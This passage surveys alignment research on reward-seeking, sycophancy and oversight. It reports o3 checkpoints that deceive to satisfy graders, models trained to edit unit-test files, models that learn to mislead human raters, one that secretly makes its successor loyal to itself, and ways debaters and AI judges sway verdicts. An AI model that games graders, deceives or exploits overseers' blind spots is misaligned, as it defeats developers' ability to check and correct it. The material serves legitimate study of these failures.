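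To check the method, the researchers built three models, one meant to favour the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model meant to favour users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had shifted it towards users, but not enough to overcome that preference.

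They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, little changed over the run. The grader's influence clearly grew on some tasks, but the results were mixed on others.

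Another version of the experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
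|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke promises before it had seen any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The 9% is more informative, because in that condition the late checkpoint kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. It did so because it had learned that honesty scored well. The same pattern appeared on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators.

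In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whatever the outcome. It then predicted that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest refusal, described its own plan as deception, and carried it out. This is a case of what Barnett and Yudkowsky agreed was possible, a model that knows what people value but doesn't pursue it.

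Reward-seeking therefore counts as a technical problem under the two-part test. The model had an accurate record of what the leadership wanted, at least in the imaginary world, and perfect control would have made it act on that record.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. In one test of programming style, the grader's influence after this training rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned the models' particular cheats, so the training had probably taught them something broader than how to edit a file.

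The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, on mostly short tasks, and not from the version of o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a course in AI safety research, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret. They had needed many attempts to get the documents to work, and a poor set of documents would look the same as a model that doesn't care about its grader. For now, it is reasonable to believe that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

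Released models show signs of related behaviour. METR, which tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and, in one of its standard set-ups, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of attention to graders in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Neither finding shows that the model would choose its grader over its developers in a conflict, which is what the o3 experiment measured.

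### Why varied training might make this worse

When a model learns the wrong lesson, the usual remedy is more varied training. If the coin is sometimes on the left, an agent that always runs to the right will lose points. Højmark and colleagues doubt that varied training would remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores well however the training varies.

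Variety might even help reward-seeking to spread. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris point out that quite different motives can lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. An AI might seek reward itself, follow a collection of habits that each suit a particular context, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Which motive prevails depends partly on how often each can earn reward.

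The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Let $f$ be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, $\bar A$ the amount by which those attempts beat the average score, and $k$ a constant of the training recipe. With each batch of attempts, the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, grows by

$$\Delta\theta = k\,f\,\bar A$$

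Two behaviours might raise the score equally. One is a trick that works on a single kind of task and appears in 10% of attempts at it. The other is reasoning about what the grader rewards, which works on every kind of task but appears in only 1% of attempts. If training uses only the kind of task the trick works on, $f$ is 0.10 for the trick and 0.01 for the reasoning, so training strengthens the trick ten times as fast. If the same total amount of training is spread equally over twenty kinds of task, the trick appears in only 0.5% of all attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning twice as fast as the trick.

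These invented numbers describe only the start of training, since both shares change as it goes on. But they help explain a prediction in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, which introduces a framework for measuring why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking always takes over if training is varied enough, though it needs more variety when it is rarer.

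Beam's developers compared predictions of this general type with the results of 318 training runs. They found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, though it could change dramatically during training. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. This supports the general approach but doesn't test the specific claim about variety and reward-seeking.

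If the claim is right, understanding people better would not solve the problem, because developers could describe human wishes perfectly in many varied environments and still teach a model to look for the grader in each one.

### Graders as stand-ins for people

Someone who thinks alignment requires understanding people can read the same experiments differently. Developers use graders because people can't score every output themselves. A reward model copies raters' choices, and a programmer wrote the unit tests, so these graders miss what the raters didn't notice or the programmer didn't think of. Lang and colleagues proved a version of this point for raters who see only part of an AI's work. Sycophancy may be reward-seeking with a person's approval as the score.

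On this reading, reward-seeking does damage only where a grader departs from what people want. Better judges would make such mismatches rarer, which is a good reason to study judges. In the o3 experiment, however, knowing that people value honesty would not have enabled the unit tests to detect whether the model had kept its promise. Somebody would have had to check, which takes access to the model's actions more than insight into human values.

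Better human judgement, or even a grader that never made a mistake, would make a reward-seeking model behave better under supervision but would not change its aim. Højmark and colleagues argue that when no grader is present, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intend. The late o3 checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when honesty seemed to score well, and a developer who saw only those results might have trusted it.

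### Characters from human writing

Understanding people may also help explain where the bad behaviour comes from. OpenAI researchers cited by Betley and colleagues examined the internals of models trained on insecure code and similar tasks. They found that the training had strengthened an internal feature they call a "toxic persona", which then became active in conversations unrelated to code. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Bad examples may make it more likely to play a malicious character that people have already written, rather than teach it malice.

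If so, what people write about AI might affect how AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The researchers added AI-written articles, stories and lecture transcripts to the training text of two models, making up about 1% of it. In these, an AI faces a risky choice and acts either well or badly.

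The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between two options. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The added documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

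| Text about AI in the training data | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues describe these results as evidence that expectations about AI can be self-fulfilling. The evidence is much stronger for good expectations than for bad ones. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the 51% is hard to tell from chance, and the documents about misaligned AIs made no difference on questions they did not cover. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the documents about well-behaved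 AIs had a far larger effect, which carried over to situations they did not describe.

The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also chose it less than 34% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such documents may have made the bad behaviour easier to remove in later training. This is another reason to doubt that training on pessimistic writing about AI reliably makes a model misaligned.

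Choosing between two written options is also much easier than passing up chances to misbehave during a long task. The questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and the model could act differently when it uses real tools. The study shows that training text can shift those predictions in small models, but not that the shift would last through the large amounts of reinforcement learning that produced reward-seeking in o3.

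The failure still counts as technical under the two-part test. Tice and colleagues knew which option was aligned, and their most effective remedy was to add documents they had generated with other language models. Knowledge of people would matter for deciding what a good character should do in cases less clear than secretly sabotaging one's successor.

A model can also acquire bad character from training data in which a human reader would recognise nothing bad. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with lists of numbers written by a model they had told to be evil. The lists often included 666 and 911, so human culture could explain the effect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 to generate number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666, 911 and 187, the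 section of California's penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person checking them for safety would have seen only numbers.

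## Experiments on the people who rate AI answers

Nobody could have spotted the danger in those number lists by reading them, but raters usually judge readable text, in which a careful person could often find the fault. It therefore matters how and when raters miss it. One rater's mistake does little harm, but if raters regularly favour certain bad answers, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly, and training can then teach the assistant to produce more of them. Researchers have tested each of these steps, most often on sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

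### Which answers raters favour

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether raters had encouraged AI models to tell users what they want to hear. It used GPT-4 to note how the two answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which one the rater chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

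Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to label users' claims as valid, invalid or something in between. For three datasets, they then measured how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
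|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement was warranted, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena's users, however, favoured agreement most strongly on mistaken moral claims. The datasets contain different conversations, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to who was choosing, but the size of the bias clearly varies between ways of collecting judgements.

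Raters also respond to an answer's appearance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. People chose the answer laid out as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the answer containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

### Tired raters and loosely held choices

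The evidence on fatigue is thinner. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. In the late batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of side-by-side judgements of AI answers fell hour by hour, but it had only five annotators for each method. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stressful work could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, and they present a plan for testing this.

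Even fresh raters may not hold their preferences firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Venus became associated with the Devil, but after the swap praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

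The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, which is a reason to distrust their explanations, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong. The swap came after participants had clicked on their choice, and reward models are trained on those clicks. Participants also saw only one answer on the explanation page, so they had to remember what they had read.

### What the reward model learns

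Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased choices lead to a biased reward model. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and compare answers that agree with answers that correct the user. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model will score agreement higher on average exactly when this quantity is positive:

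$$B=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without biasing the reward model towards it, if they reject it strongly enough in the rest. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth. The logarithm of the odds is about 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward model will favour correction.

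Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for 30–40% of the prompts.

Sharma and colleagues found that corrections scored better when they explained the user's mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

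Some of a reward model's errors do not come from its raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). This error is partly technical, because a model that had learned exactly what the raters wanted would not have made it. For sycophancy, however, the reward models chose the exaggerated version about as often as people did.

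### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also show how a modest bias in the reward model can become a large one in the assistant. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores $g$ higher than every correcting one. If the assistant agreed with a false belief with probability $p_0$ before reinforcement learning, and training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, the new probability $p$ satisfies

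$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{g/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, as in InstructGPT's training. Suppose $g$ is 0.5, the flattering answer's score advantage in the earlier example, where raters picked it 62% of the time. An assistant that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time will do so 40% of the time after training with $\beta=0.5$, and 97% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Real answers vary in score and real training stops short of this ideal, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism, not its usual size. By the same formula, training makes the assistant less sycophantic if corrections score higher.

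Shapira and colleagues tested that prediction by generating many answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. As they generated more answers, the one they kept became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 grew during reinforcement learning, but selecting high-scoring answers reduced others. The model was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Raters' preferences are therefore one of several sources of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another when they put a short profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any further training.

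### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Raters also miss errors that have nothing to do with flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive or were long. They tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit such weaknesses.

In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice between two options. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

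| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

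Raters' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 points after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one case, the raters' judgements became less accurate than chance.

The trained models invented relevant-sounding statistics and argued consistently, while the untrained models often contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests that raters thought to write. The students spent slightly longer on its programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

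As a check, the researchers trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

In the passage task, three minutes was too little to read 5,000 tokens with care, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated human judgement. The researchers chose this reward because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The experiment shows that standard training can widen the gap between looking right and being right when people are short of time, but it didn't measure the gap for current models and better-supported raters.

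### Raters who have already seen the AI's answer

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time.

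In the first study, 192 online participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer every time. The odds they gave the AI's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right, but also about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

The second study gave people a better chance, with 106 paid freelancers working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Their final accuracy was 73–74%. Half of them also received AI-written research tips, which did not help. After their research, people had become more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, as did a later group who could earn \$15 for each correct answer.

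Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people sought or favoured evidence for what they already believed. That is plausible, but the design doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that a web search on a hard question may turn up misleading evidence whatever the searcher believes. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer also averaged 73%, so seeing it did not obviously reduce accuracy overall.

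The AI's answer may still have made people's mistakes more alike. Scores among those who saw only that answer had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Luck alone would have produced about 6 if everyone had had the same chance of being right on every question. The narrower spread suggests that people tended to miss the same questions.

### Errors that more raters do not remove

Hiring more raters helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose developers take a majority vote among raters who are each right 70% of the time on average. This average could arise in two ways. In the first, every question is equally hard and raters err independently. In the second, raters are right 80% of the time on four questions in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, which contains something that misleads most people, such as an invented statistic.

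| Raters per question | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared error on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

In the second case, accuracy can't rise much above 80%. On the misleading questions, it falls from 30% with one rater to 2% with twenty-five. If a developer checked one panel of twenty-five against a second, both would almost always give the same wrong verdict on those questions, and the developer might take their agreement as confirmation.

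Wu's experiments with deliberately reversed labels show that the harm to a reward model also depends on which comparisons are mislabelled. When Wu reversed 10% of HH-RLHF's labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than a point. Reversing 30% of the labels did limited damage when they came from the clearest comparisons, but nearly destroyed the signal when they came from the closest ones. Raters are also most likely to be swayed by mood, wording or layout when a comparison is close.

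### Filtering and correcting the labels

Engineers can reasonably reply that if raters err in regular ways, developers can remove the unreliable labels or correct for the bias.

Filtering works best on careless raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion. They propose repeating questions and varying the wording to see which answers are stable. In two datasets, the raters who contradicted themselves most did not err at random. For 18.6% of prompts, removing them reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

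That result shows that filtering matters, but not that the filtered verdict is better. A rater who recognizes that a case is hard may also answer inconsistently, and a rater with a steady bias passes every test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent while judging different qualities.

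Statistical correction works better on a steady bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the simple case above, that penalty is the unearned lead, $g$. Their result is theoretical, and using it would require a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a different correction on real reward models. They added training pairs in which the padded or flattering answer was rejected, and the models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

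Both corrections need someone to identify the bias first. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to ask people about hundreds of controlled pairs before they knew how far the reward models' ratings differed from people's. The fix was technical, but they needed a small study of human judgement to know what to correct.

### AI raters and written rules

Developers could also replace raters with AI models that judge answers by written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, because these models need not inherit the biases in human choices.

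Current AI judges are also biased, and some of their biases are worse than people's. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The order of the answers also affects AI judges. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge matched human choices 63% of the time when the answer that people preferred came first, and 69% when it came second. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer over 60% of the time, while people chose it half the time. Written criteria don't remove the problem, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering them changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

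Developers can reduce order effects by asking for each judgement in several orders and averaging the results. Errors that AI judges share are harder to remove. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* agreed with one another about 80% of the time, but with people only about 70% of the time. Some of that difference may come from human mistakes. The judges could also have learned the same quirks, in which case a panel of them would behave like the misled raters in the table.

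The rules can introduce errors too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, using an AI judge that applied either these rules or rules that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original rules for all 20 values. The gap was small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

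A person who read the social harmony rules would probably have caught the problem. The rules for supportiveness, which rewarded answers that "validate their views", look more harmless, yet they produced the largest gap, at 6 points. Even so, the best argument for this approach is that checking a page of rules takes much less work than checking thousands of judgements, and people can take their time over it. But a reader can't be sure how a model will respond to a rule until somebody trains a model on it and tests the result.

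Bhattacharjee and colleagues used human judgements as the standard for testing their AI grader. It matched the judgements of three of the authors about 92% of the time on 299 examples, and those of five experts about 93% of the time on another 99. AI judges can reduce the number of human judgements that training needs, but the few that remain then matter more.

### Experts and high stakes

Most of these experiments gave short tasks to raters who were not specialists and were not responsible for the outcome. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, and Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose topics that their participants didn't know. A surgeon reviewing advice about a real patient has relevant knowledge, colleagues to consult and often more than 20 minutes, and would probably notice an invented statistic that fooled a freelancer.

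Using expert raters might also just change which errors remain, because a model trained on surgeons' approval could keep the errors that surgeons miss. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it a reasonable concern.

Higher pay is a poor substitute for high stakes, and its effect is unclear. Recchia and colleagues' later participants could earn the bonus and scored about the same as the earlier ones, but the researchers had also changed the instructions. Differences between people may matter more. Ten participants worked without the AI's answer. Two of them got nearly 90% of the questions right, better than any of the 106 who saw the answer, and two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show why the best two did well. Developers could try to find and hire raters like them, but these experiments didn't test whether such people would resist a model trained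 to win their approval.

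## Experiments on people judging with AI help

Developers who can't hire enough people like those two could give ordinary raters better help, which is the purpose of scalable oversight. The help usually comes from another AI, which may also be wrong. Researchers have tested two main approaches with people. In one, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The other combines a person's judgement with an AI's, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

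### Debates between people

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the first approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It depends on lying convincingly being harder than exposing a lie. If that holds, a judge can tell which debater is right even on a question the judge could not have answered alone.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested the idea in late 2019 with people in every role, much as Irving and Askell had suggested. The team used physics puzzles that confuse most people but that some experts find easy. One expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Free-form written debates went badly, even with clever and motivated judges, because the dishonest debater could call the question ambiguous or change the subject whenever the discussion reached a weak point. The team then required debaters to state exactly which claim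 they were disputing. It also had judges pick the better of two answers instead of deciding whether an answer was true, because truth can depend on definitions.

The rules dealt with evasion, but in *Debate update* Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error nobody can find. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, yet any single step the honest debater challenges will almost certainly turn out to be right. The honest debater can insist there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

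According to the UK AI Security Institute, this problem of obfuscated arguments also affects debates that split a hard question into easier ones, since a dishonest debater can easily set the honest one a task that is too hard to complete. Theorists have developed newer debate rules that avoid this, provided that small changes in the probability of each step don't change the final answer. That condition matters because, in an argument like the one above, slight doubts about every step add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

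### Judges who can't see the text

In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that judges without full access to a long text were no more accurate after reading a short argument for each answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

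Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled debaters. They hired half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiment. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Other judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a rater sees one side's case. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultation. Many of the errors in consultations arose because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

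Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the hidden text. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and judges did better still when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues report that when judges in Khan's experiments had a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with more persuasive advisers, which made them less accurate because the advisers were wrong half the time.

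These gains may depend on the judge being unable to see the text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and gave them the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Raters who check a proof or a long program for a developer are often in that position, because they can see all of it but don't understand it.

### Debate against strong beliefs

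Two recent trials tested whether debate helps people who begin with a mistaken view. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued over three rounds, and the judges could question them.

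Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 507 people across five conditions. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

| Trial | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
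|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' trial, debate worked better than consultation largely because it made judges less likely to abandon correct answers. When a single adviser wrongly contradicted a judge whose first answer was correct, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultations but only 9% of debates. Sceptical judges were also about 5 points more accurate after debates than after consultations, but a difference of that size could be chance.

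In the other trial, accuracy rose 16 points to 57.6%, which is hard to tell from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Debate had corrected judges' false starting point without giving them much knowledge of the subject. Majority votes did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%, and to 65% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

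An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a poor model of a real assistant. A useful oversight method has to be more accurate than simply agreeing with the AI. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies, always agreeing would have scored 75%. Half of the participants in that study read arguments for both answers before they questioned the AI. They averaged 73%, against 69% for the others. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but brought no significant gain overall because people also trusted the AI less when it was right.

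Debaters can also win for the wrong reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a slanted style without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved towards the slanted side by about 9 points on average, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges could identify the slanted side afterwards, and those who could were less likely to have voted for it. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But they chose the slanting techniques by hand, and a model trained to win debates might find more effective ones.

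Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to look at evidence. But it fits Michael and colleagues' results, where debate helped by revealing passages that were hidden from the judges.

Debate is still an experimental method. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight protocol in production.

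### How much a perfect combination could gain

The second approach relies on complementarity, a gain in accuracy from combining the judgements of humans and AIs that make different mistakes. The person doesn't have to outperform the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far, with 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions. Others asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was lying, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

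A panel of three raters judged each item without help, and their most common answer became the panel's answer. The panels were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Each item falls into one of four groups.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Panel wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because on those items a human answer would correct the AI. The 15.5% is the risk, because there a human answer would replace a correct one. Someone who always knew whom to believe would be right whenever either source was, which gives

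$$65.3\%+12.7\%=78.0\%$$

The gain over the better single source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Two equally accurate sources can therefore offer a large gain or none, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. On items held back for testing, a perfect chooser between a panel and either model would have scored 78–79%, compared with 75% for a perfect chooser between the two models.

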